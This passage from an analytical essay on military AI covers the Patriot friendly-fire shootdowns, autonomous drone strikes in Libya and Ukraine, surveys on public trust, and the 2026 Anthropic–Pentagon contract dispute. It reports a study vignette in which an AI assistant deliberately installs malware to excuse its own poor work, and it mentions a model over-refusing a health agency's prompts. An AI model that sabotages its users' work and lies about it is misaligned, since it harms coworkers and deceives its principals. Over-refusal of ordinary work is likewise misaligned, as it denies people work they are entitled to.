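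Khlaaf and Myers West argue about methods and institutions, and don't show that accidents have become more common. For autonomous weapons, "replaced" would also be too strong a word for what has happened to the old standards, because Directive 3000.09, at least in its 2023 version, still requires designers to follow the military's long-established system safety standard. But the directive does not cover software that isn't part of a weapon, and Tan considers it unclear how the Pentagon's definitions apply to AI agents that plan attacks and recommend them to commanders. Armed forces are most likely to use general-purpose models in decision-support systems of this kind, so the criticism applies more strongly to them. Hegseth's instruction to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their release also leaves engineers little time to build a traditional safety case.

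### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-documented accidents with a highly automated weapon are more than 20 years old. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them by speed, height and path, and fires missiles at those classified as hostile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft on their own side, killing three airmen.

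On 23 March, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as an enemy missile aimed at the battery's radar. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify aircraft, and the crew fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. A British inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery had also gone to war before its own communications equipment arrived, which made it harder for the crew to check with other units what they were seeing.

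The next day, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and hit it, without hurting anyone. On 2 April, another Patriot unit mistook an American Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing Lieutenant Nathan White. Scharre later wrote that an officer had ordered the launchers made ready without realising that they were in automatic mode and would fire at once.

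The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated the shootdowns and published its report in 2005. The Patriot operated largely automatically, and the army had trained its operators to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks the designers had in mind, but Iraq fired few missiles, while the coalition's aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. If the chance of a mistake was the same on each flight, a trial with 500 flights would have had only about a 2% chance of revealing the problem. A weapon can therefore make few or no mistakes in tests and still kill friendly pilots in a large war.

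But some of the faults were already known. The system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A more careful army could have fixed it in peacetime.

Ordinary error and neglect explain these deaths better than competition does. Iraq was a far weaker enemy, and the United States was not racing it to build air defences. The urgency of the invasion contributed, because it left the battery without communications equipment that would have made it safer. Rivalry had an earlier influence. Engineers designed the Patriot during the Cold War to withstand mass attacks by Soviet aircraft, which gave them a reason to make it react quickly and automatically.

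The Tornado crew also died even though people decided to fire. When the software is wrong, operators need the time, information and confidence to disagree with it, and the Patriot's operators had little of each. Yet operator-supervised weapons that defend bases against missiles can now skip the Pentagon's senior review.

### Libya, Ukraine and the "first" autonomous killing

Journalists have announced the first killing by an autonomous weapon several times. The earliest well-known candidate is the Kargu-2 attack in Libya in 2020. Geopolemic's *Lethal, autonomous weapons use in Ukraine* quotes the UN's sentence about it, which says that retreating forces came under attack from armed drones "or lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The word "or" leaves open the possibility that the attackers were ordinary drones. The UN's experts also wrote that operators had programmed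 the weapons to attack without a data connection, but they gave few technical details and did not clearly state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone.

It is "impossible to say" whether the drones in the Libya attack acted autonomously, according to *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The drones may have picked out their own targets, or they may only have followed moving objects, as heat-seeking missiles do. An observer on the ground could not have told the difference, and even taking a drone apart might not show which it had done.

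UNIDIR's commentary suggests that the drones were probably unreliable in such a complicated environment, and that their owners used them anyway. It predicts that the first users of autonomous weapons will be forces that don't mind imperfect weapons and care little about the harm, rather than the rich, cautious states that lead in the technology. This route to unsafe weapons would differ from the one in the race models. The Libyan government's forces were fighting a civil war near their own capital and had obtained the drones in breach of an arms embargo. Wartime need and a willing supplier are enough to explain the attack, without any competition in AI.

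The next disputed case is from Ukraine. In June 2026, New Scientist reported that a Ukrainian drone maker had tested ten autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut two years earlier, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that operators had no connection to the drones and could not watch their video. SOFX, a military news site, quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Human-piloted drones later flew over to inspect the results.

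No footage shows the autonomous drones hitting anyone, and Ukraine has not confirmed the test. Its official position is that it does not field weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, that policy did not prevent the test, though testing a weapon once is not the same as fielding it. The drones' safety depended entirely on whether the Ukrainians had chosen an area with only enemy soldiers in it. A drone instructed to destroy everything would not spare a medic, a soldier trying to surrender or a civilian who had refused to leave home.

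Small Wars Journal also points out that weapons with no radio link may leave no video or operator's log. This makes it harder for the army to notice when something goes wrong and for investigators to work out what happened. A small number of reported accidents is therefore weak evidence that autonomous weapons are safe.

### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). On 24 August The New York Times published Kramer's (2026) investigation of the strike, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Kramer concludes from interviews with Ukrainian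 commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators that no pilot was guiding the drone.

The drone's operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. On the way, it compared the ground below with stored images to keep on course. Near the station, its software was supposed to find the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. But the drone failed to get round a nearby building, and the explosion killed people close by. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said the training had taken place in virtual reality. A simulation may not have prepared the drone for every obstacle in a real city, though nobody has shown that this caused the crash.

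The evidence that the drone was autonomous is fairly strong. It was one of about six flying together, none of which was sending radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for contact with a pilot. The computer's data was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read which objects the software was looking for. However, the Ukrainian side supplied most of this evidence, and the two wrecks it showed reporters were similar drones that had not exploded, not the one that killed the three people. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

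Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, said the strike would be the first documented case of a *Russian* drone with such a system killing civilians. Reports from Libya and Bakhmut suggest that autonomous weapons may already have killed people before then.

The crash was a failure of navigation, and a pilot with a working video link might have avoided the building. But hitting the propane tanks at the petrol station might have been worse, because they are explosive and the place is full of civilians. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has been aiming its experimental drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps, as well as at military recruitment offices. More reliable software would have hit the tanks more often, so the danger was due more to the people who chose the target than to the software's error.

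Competition still helps explain why the drone existed. Drone pilots have become prime targets in this war, which gives both sides another reason, besides jamming, to want drones that can finish an attack alone. Ukraine has tested drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, with no reported deaths. But competition doesn't explain why Russia would test its drones over an inhabited city, as Ukrainian officials say it has since May. Russian airstrikes had already killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians without this technology. An army that cares so little about harming civilians avoids the cost of a test range and learns how its drones perform against real buildings and defences. This is the strongest evidence so far that a country at war has endangered civilians to test an autonomous weapon.

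Some experts, however, argue that the law should one day require weapons to have AI. An artillery shell will hit a school bus that has just stopped where it is about to land, whereas a drone with a camera could detect the bus and turn away. That is a real advantage, but only if the army wants it and developers train the drone to recognise buses and program it not to hit them. The Zaporizhzhia drone's developers had apparently trained it to look for propane tanks.

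### Minab, February 2026

Disasters in wars that involve AI can have other causes. On 28 February 2026, during the American war with Iran, a strike hit a school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The American inquiry blamed outdated target data rather than the AI. If that finding is right, the best explanation is ordinary error. In many earlier wars, armies hit the wrong buildings because their information was old. In 1999, for example, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on maps and databases that did not show its current location.

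The finding makes Minab a poor example of a malfunctioning autonomous weapon, but the case is still relevant to military AI. Tan writes that AI automated or advised on some of the steps before and after weapons were fired in the Iran war. Software that helps officers attack more targets also leads them to act on more of the errors in their target lists. Suppose that 1% of the places on a list have changed use since anyone last checked. A campaign that strikes 100 places on the list will hit one wrong place on average, and a campaign that strikes 1,000 will hit ten, even if the software makes no mistakes of its own.

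Urgency may make the problem worse if planners, trying to keep up, stop checking old entries. The inquiry's conclusion about the data does not establish whether they did so at Minab, and a race with a rival is not needed to explain what happened there. Fixing the problem would hardly slow an army down. A computer can easily flag every target that nobody has reviewed for a year, and an officer can then look at a recent photograph before approving the strike.

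## Does distrust of AI weapons spread to civilian AI?

The backlash that the 2015 signatories feared would happen only if people disliked military AI and that dislike changed their minds about civilian AI, such as systems that read X-rays or drive taxis. Surveys give a fairly good picture of what people think of military AI. It is harder to find out whether dislike spreads, and the best evidence comes from experiments about office assistants and welfare payments.

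### Public opinion on six military uses

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 internet users, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). Three of the uses help to kill people and three don't, and within each set the software's autonomy increases from one use to the next.

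| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | All nine countries | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.27 | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 5.05 | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 |
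| Suggesting attacks during a battle | 4.92 | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.51 | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 |

The middle of the scale is 4, so on average people leaned towards accepting every use. Only the British rating of the system that kills without human intervention fell below 4, and that system was the least popular use in all nine countries. The drop in ratings from software that suggests attacks to software that carries them out is slightly larger than all the other drops in the table combined.

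An average near the middle can hide strong disagreement. Americans' ratings of the autonomous system varied about as much as if equal numbers had picked each of the seven answers. A backlash could therefore come from a large minority who strongly object, even if the average person doesn't.

About 1,100 respondents gave no opinion on any of the six uses. People who saw few benefits in AI, or who objected in principle to letting machines kill, were more likely to give no opinion. The averages exclude these 1,100 respondents, so they probably overstate support slightly. The survey also did not cover countries that were at war, including Ukraine, Russia and Israel.

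### Who supports military AI

Respondents also rated four statements about the benefits of AI in general, such as economic growth and better planning by governments, and four about its risks, such as mass unemployment and a threat to humanity's existence. Other questions measured how willing people were to see their country use force, how much they trusted the major powers and international rules, and whether they had a moral objection to autonomous weapons. Jungherr and colleagues then estimated how support for military AI varied with each attitude, holding the others constant.

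Belief in AI's benefits was by far the best predictor of support. Each extra point on the benefits scale went with 0.45 points more support, averaged over the six uses. Someone who rated the benefits at 6 would typically be 1.35 points more supportive than an otherwise similar person who rated them at 3. That is bigger than the difference in support between using AI to read satellite images and using it to kill without human intervention. Willingness to use force was the second-best predictor, at 0.17 points. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support.

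A moral objection to autonomous weapons made almost no difference to support for the six uses as a whole. It predicted lower ratings for the autonomous system, but belief in AI's benefits was about four times as strong a predictor of that system's ratings.

Each extra point of perceived risk from AI went with 0.10 points more support for military AI, although the researchers had expected less support. They suggest that the security dilemma may explain this. A person who thinks AI is dangerous, and expects other countries to build AI weapons anyway, may conclude that their own country needs them too. If so, alarming the public about AI weapons could increase support for building them. The researchers also suggest that people who rate the risks highly may think AI is important in general, and so expect it to matter in war.

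Another possible explanation is that some people give high ratings to almost any statement. Taiwanese respondents, for example, agreed on average both that their country should do everything it could to prevent attacks by expansionist states, including using military force (5.31), and that using military force is never justified (5.48). This habit would raise ratings of AI's risks, benefits and military uses together. It could explain an effect as small as 0.10, but not easily one as large as 0.45.

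### How far the answers depend on the question

The same people can appear strongly opposed to autonomous weapons or fairly relaxed about them, depending on the question. Americans gave an average of 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never decide over life and death without human control. But they gave 4.31 to a system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention", which a strict application of that principle would place near the bottom of the scale.

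The question's wording probably explains much of the gap. Respondents were rating a *defence* system that destroyed *enemy* units on a *battlefield*, so the description didn't suggest an invasion or civilian deaths. Jungherr and colleagues think an offensive weapon would have been less popular. Their results are therefore compatible with the poll Russell cites, in which most people favoured a ban. Someone can want a worldwide ban and still want their own army to have such a system until the ban exists.

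Opinion also depends on how threatened people feel. Jungherr's team cites earlier research, including Michael Horowitz's 2016 article on the killer robots debate, that links feeling more threatened to more support for new military technology. Horowitz and Sarah Maxey later found that some opponents of autonomous weapons object on moral grounds, while others would change their minds if the weapons worked well. In their own survey, Jungherr and colleagues found that people in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI.

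Opinions that shift with a few words of context are probably not deeply held, and they could move against military AI as easily as towards it. The interviews ran from 28 January to 2 March 2026, ending two days after the strike on the school in Minab and four months before the drone crash in Zaporizhzhia. The survey found no general revulsion against military AI at that point, but it doesn't show how people would respond to a massacre by a weapon they knew had chosen its own targets.

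### Which opinion influences the other

Views of military AI are closely linked to views of AI in general, but Jungherr and colleagues think the influence mostly runs from general views to military ones. Few people have any experience of military AI, so they judge it by the AI they know from chatbots, image generators and news about AI at work. If they are right, the link gives little support to the backlash claim, which is that opinions about AI weapons change opinions about civilian AI.

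A correlation between people's opinions of AI in general and of military AI doesn't show whether one affects the other. A woman who thinks well of AI and approves of her army's drones may have become more comfortable with the drones after using a helpful chatbot. She may instead think better of AI because the drones protected her country. Or she may be an engineer who likes most new machines, in which case neither opinion caused the other. Her survey answers would be the same in all three cases, and the researchers acknowledge that their data cannot show causes.

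In one of their results, people who object to autonomous weapons don't object to the same army using AI on satellite images. That doesn't show they would accept a hospital using AI on X-rays, because the statistical model compares people who hold equal views of AI's benefits. If horror at autonomous weapons made people think less of AI in general, and this lower opinion reduced their support for other military uses, the whole drop would be attributed in the model to the lower opinion and none of it to the horror. The same result could therefore appear even if the effect that the 2015 signatories predicted were real.

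The toaster explanation is probably right in ordinary times, because people use civilian AI every day and seldom think about weapons. It could fail after a disaster involving an AI weapon. Everyone would have heard of the weapon, and a patient who had never knowingly dealt with medical AI might have little else to judge it by. To test this, researchers need to change what people believe about one AI and measure whether their opinion of others changes.

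### One assistant's sabotage

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, did this with short invented stories. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, which was a chatbot for some readers and a person for others. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malware onto the company's equipment as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupts everyone else's work, and many coworkers are scolded for poor performance. In the other version, the assistant downloads ordinary software and keeps working.

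Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to do various good and bad things, and how much moral concern it deserved. They also rated either chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. One chatbot's sabotage raised the immorality rating of all chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale, and one person's sabotage raised that of all human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The two increases did not differ to a statistically significant degree.

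The 684 participants in the second experiment showed a double standard. The assistant now had a name, Ezal, which sounded neither clearly human nor clearly artificial, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. When Ezal was an AI, the sabotage raised the immorality rating of all AIs from 2.51 to 3.61. This was a large increase, roughly 0.8 standard deviations, and about 40% of the increase in Ezal's own rating. When Ezal was a person, the rating of humans in general rose only from 4.05 to 4.15, which could easily be chance. The AI's sabotage also reduced how much moral concern people thought AIs deserved, from 4.28 to 3.65. Their rating of how likely AIs were to do good fell much less, from 4.95 to 4.73.

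Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as much alike but see humans as morally varied. They did not test this explanation. They also changed several things between the experiments, including the name and breadth of the group, so it isn't clear which change caused the difference in results.

The ratings suggest a related explanation, which is that misbehavior by an AI surprised participants more than misbehavior by a human. Participants already had a fairly low opinion of human morality but had expected better of AIs. Even after reading about the sabotage, they considered AIs less likely than humans to behave badly. If surprise drives the effect, it should weaken as people hear about more misbehaving AIs, though by then their opinion of AI would already have fallen.

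These moral judgements are different from trust. Someone may decide that AIs are less honest than they had thought and still let one plan their route to work. The researchers also measured opinions only minutes after participants had read a paragraph about an imaginary office, so it is not known whether the effect would have lasted until the following week.

### One algorithm's mistakes

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) comes closer to measuring trust. It reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants in total. In the first, some participants read a version of a real news story from Arkansas about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy. An algorithm had cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. Others read the same story with a person in place of the algorithm. Participants then estimated how likely a *different* algorithm, or a different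 person, was to get such calculations wrong in Kentucky.

People who had read about the algorithm gave an average rating of 5.32 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.84 for those who had read about the person, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a random participant from the algorithm group would give a higher rating than a random participant from the other group about 60% of the time. The result was almost the same in a sample that matched the American population and in a sample of people with a background in computing or technology. In most of the later experiments, the difference was between 0.3 and 0.65 standard deviations.

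The effect extended to what people said they would do. Some parents read that an algorithm had miscalculated family benefits in Michigan, and were asked about applying for such benefits in a state that used an algorithm. They were about one point less willing to apply, on a seven-point scale, than parents who had read about a human's mistakes and would be dealing with a human. In another experiment, trust in a police department that used an algorithm was 2.52 after a different department's algorithm had failed, compared with 4.02 when both departments relied on people.

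Much like Manoli's team, Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing algorithms as alike, and they tested that explanation. Participants rated algorithms as more alike than people are, and those who saw more similarity expected more mistakes. When the researchers told participants that different states bought their algorithms from different contractors and that the programs had little in common, the expected chance of another failure fell from 5.28 to 4.64, which was no longer significantly different from the figure for people. If the effect came from a general dislike of algorithms, this information should not have weakened it. The effect was clear only among people who were uncomfortable with new technology, and knowledge of AI, as measured by a 16-question test, made no difference.

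Human supervision removed the effect too. After an algorithm had failed in Michigan, people rated the chance of errors by an algorithm working alone in Ohio at 5.39. The rating was 4.30 when the Ohio algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision, slightly below the 4.60 that others gave for a person working alone after a human failure.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no comparison group that read about a working algorithm, or about no algorithm at all. People expected more errors after an algorithm's failure than after a person's, but they might have expected more errors from algorithms to begin with, so the experiments don't show how much the failure changed anyone's mind. The algorithms also did the same kind of work in both states. It is fairly reasonable to worry about a benefits calculator in Kentucky after one has failed in Arkansas, but less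 reasonable to worry about an X-ray program.

### From the office to the battlefield

None of these experiments involved a weapon. A weapon could plausibly damage AI's reputation more or less than Ezal did.

AI weapons could spread more distrust than Ezal because they can do much more harm. Ezal got some people into trouble at work, whereas an autonomous weapon could kill a bus full of children, and people might watch the footage for weeks. The kind of mistake could also matter. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), a blog post, quotes research in which people infer too much from an AI's failures at tasks that humans find easy. Any soldier can recognise a school bus, so a weapon that could not would look incompetent at everything, even though software that fails at easy tasks may be excellent at hard ones.

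But a weapon can also appal people when it works perfectly. A drone that finds and kills a fleeing soldier gives people no reason to think that AI is bad at recognising things. If anything, it suggests that the X-ray program works well. People might be both disgusted and impressed, and keep using medical AI while campaigning against the drone. The experiments don't show which reaction would be stronger, because Manoli's team measured moral judgements, Longoni's measured expected mistakes, and neither tested one against the other.

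Whether distrust spreads also depends on whom people blame. In the office story, the AI acted on its own initiative and for selfish reasons. With a weapon, people could also blame the army that launched it and the company that built it. Manoli and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed service robots less than the firms that used them. Blaming a company seems to limit the spread. In one of their experiments, Longoni and colleagues attributed the same error to an algorithm, a person or a brand. People rated the chance that another algorithm would fail at 5.14, compared with 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. This suggests that a scandal does less harm to trust in AI as a whole if people see it as one company's fault. For instance, ChatGPT users who were angry about OpenAI's military work in 2026 could blame a particular company.

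People also judge AI by what it is for. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, concludes that people tend to accept AI that helps a professional, as in medical diagnosis, and are more sceptical when it replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties, as in security and surveillance. Trust in a hospital's AI may come largely from trust in hospitals, and a drone strike gives patients little reason to trust their hospital less.

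This makes automatic spillover less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people can trust two things to different degrees while their trust in both rises and falls together. If trust in medical AI fell from 70% to 60% while trust in military AI fell from 40% to 30%, a survey taken before or after the drop would show the same 30-point gap, with people clearly distinguishing between the two.

If the results about supervision carry over from welfare offices, a backlash against AI weapons might badly damage trust in driverless cars but barely affect trust in radiology software. A program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray for a radiologist resembles the Ohio algorithm that assisted a person, and people did not hold the failure in Michigan against that algorithm. A driverless taxi resembles the algorithm that worked alone. It also has more in common with the weapon, since both move through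 streets and decide what is in front of them.

### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to show people military AI and then measure their trust in civilian AI. None of the studies above did this, although it would not be very difficult.

Researchers could randomly assign participants to five groups and give each group a different news story. One group would read about something unrelated, such as a new bridge. The other four would read about a wartime attack by either an artillery crew or an autonomous drone, which kills either ten enemy soldiers, as intended, or ten civilians by mistake.

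A few days later, in what looked like a separate survey, the participants would say how much they trusted AI to read X-rays, drive taxis and answer questions. Observing their behavior would be better still. For example, they could answer a quiz for money and choose whether to take advice from a person or an AI. A second round a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

The artillery stories are a control, because reading about dead civilians may make people gloomy about everything. If trust in X-ray software fell equally after the artillery and drone stories, the cause would be the killing, not the AI. If it fell further after the drone stories, distrust of a weapon would have spread to civilian AI, as the 2015 signatories feared.

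Comparing responses to the two drone stories could also help explain any loss of trust. If trust fell only when the drone killed civilians by mistake, people would be drawing conclusions about how reliable AI is. Safer weapons would then protect the reputation of civilian AI, and an arms race that made weapons less safe would make a backlash more likely. If trust also fell when the drone killed the soldiers it was meant to kill, people would be objecting to any use of such weapons, and better engineering would not help.

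Two more groups would help settle which opinion influences the other. One would read about a civilian success, such as software that caught a cancer early, and the other about a civilian failure. Both would then rate the six military uses from the survey. If these stories changed opinions of weapons more than the drone stories changed opinions of X-ray software, the toaster explanation would be the better one.

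The experiment would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups. That difference is much smaller than the effects in the office and welfare experiments. Five groups would require about 7,850 people, fewer than Jungherr and colleagues surveyed, and seven would require about 11,000.

Even a good experiment would measure the response to a single story, whereas people hear about real wars for months, along with good and bad news about civilian AI. Repeating the nine-country survey would help fill that gap. Almost all the answers to the first survey probably came before Minab, and all came before Zaporizhzhia, so a second round could show whether belief in AI's benefits had fallen most among people who had heard of those attacks. A repeat survey would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who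 follow news about the war may also differ from others in other ways, and much else happened in AI in 2026.

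## What happened when AI companies took military work?

Nobody has run the experiment, but AI companies have taken military contracts, and in response some employees have resigned and some customers have deleted an app. This behaviour is better evidence than people's answers about an imaginary office assistant. Its causes are harder to work out, because people were not chosen at random to hear the news, and many other things happened in the same weeks.

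### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were sending back more video than analysts could watch. Google helped build software to pick out people and vehicles in the footage. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees, about one in 20, signed a petition asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would let the contract expire. It also pledged not to build weapons or other technology whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".

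Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, credit the employees with halting Google's work on Maven. They studied 43 disputes over AI and concluded that success was often "partial, reversible, or limited in scope", which fits this case. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, including the data company Palantir. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge limiting weapons work, as The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) recounts. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, co-wrote the announcement, which gave global competition for leadership in AI as one reason for the change.

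Maven is weak evidence for the backlash claim. The objectors built civilian AI for a living and wanted to keep doing so. They warned in their petition that the project would damage Google's brand and make it harder to recruit talented people. That would be a loss of trust in one company, not the loss of trust in the whole field that the 2015 signatories feared.

### Anthropic's two limits

The larger test came in 2026 and involved Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in the lawsuit that followed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 signed a two-year contract with the company worth up to $200 million.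 By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It objected to autonomous weapons because it thought Claude would make mistakes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's best systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". That objection would lapse if they became reliable. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes things possible that the law was not written to address. A government may lawfully hold millions of scattered records about its citizens but lack the staff to read them all. With good enough AI, it could read every one and assemble a file on each person.

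Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, agreed with Amodei that the technology was unreliable. But in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, she accused Anthropic of exaggerating such models' abilities more than any other company, and so helping to persuade the military to use them. She would prohibit generative AI from controlling any weapon, warning that "you're going to kill noncombatants" and "your own troops."

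Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits and could not see what the military asked Claude to do. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab, he said he didn't know.

### The Pentagon's case

In the strategy memo of 9 January, Hegseth had also ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The principle behind the order is that people who answer to voters should decide how a country fights. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

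Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, also had a practical worry. He wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a battle. One of his reasons was the raid of 3 January in which American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the raid. This made Michael wonder whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them "in real time" if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

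The argument against a supplier veto is strong when the supplier wants to approve each operation, but weaker when the supplier sets two fixed limits, which the Pentagon had accepted for about two years. If the Pentagon no longer liked the terms, it could buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

The worry about refusals has some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, America's public health agency, found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But such refusals come from a model's training, so deleting two clauses from a contract would not have made Claude any less likely to refuse an order during a battle.

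"Any lawful use" is also a looser limit than it may sound, because American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. A supplier that accepts the phrase is therefore relying on the Pentagon's own rules, and Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite those rules a few months later.

### The blacklisting

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national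 security and the second that it was essential to it.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence, which is more than any such designation allows.

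Negotiations continued after Hegseth formally signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The main obstacle may have been the bulk collection of data on Americans rather than weapons. The Decoder, summarising reports in the New York Times and the Atlantic, describes it as the central issue in the final hours of negotiations. In earlier drafts, the Pentagon had repeatedly qualified its promises with phrases such as "as appropriate", which would have let it reinterpret them later.

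### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth's order, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon would use its models on classified networks. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier supported Anthropic's position. Altman said the agreement contained the same protections Anthropic had wanted, against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility in the use of force. He wrote that the Pentagon already reflected these principles "in law and policy".

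The public has seen only part of the wording that determines whether OpenAI obtained what Anthropic could not. OpenAI says its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) argues that the wording still permits anything the government considers legal. *U.S. Dept. of War Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces OpenAI* also says the limits leave "room for interpretation". Any of OpenAI's limits that rest on law and policy will change when the law and policy do.

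On Monday 2 March, after a weekend of criticism, Altman wrote that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI then amended the agreement to say more explicitly that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the company's models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The amendment dealt with surveillance first, which suggests that OpenAI thought this issue had angered people most.

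The Pentagon had also wanted a model that would refuse fewer requests. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and received a version of OpenAI's contract that described models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed it was the signed contract, then retracted this a few hours after reporters contacted OpenAI. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon asked for, but it does not establish that OpenAI agreed.

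Other companies followed. Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that on 1 May seven firms, including Google, SpaceX and OpenAI, signed agreements to put their systems on classified networks. Hegseth had been right that he could find other suppliers. If a rival will sell without a limit, a company that insists on one loses the contract without preventing the use. AI companies therefore face pressure much like that on an army that would like to test its drones for another year.

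### What the companies had agreed to do

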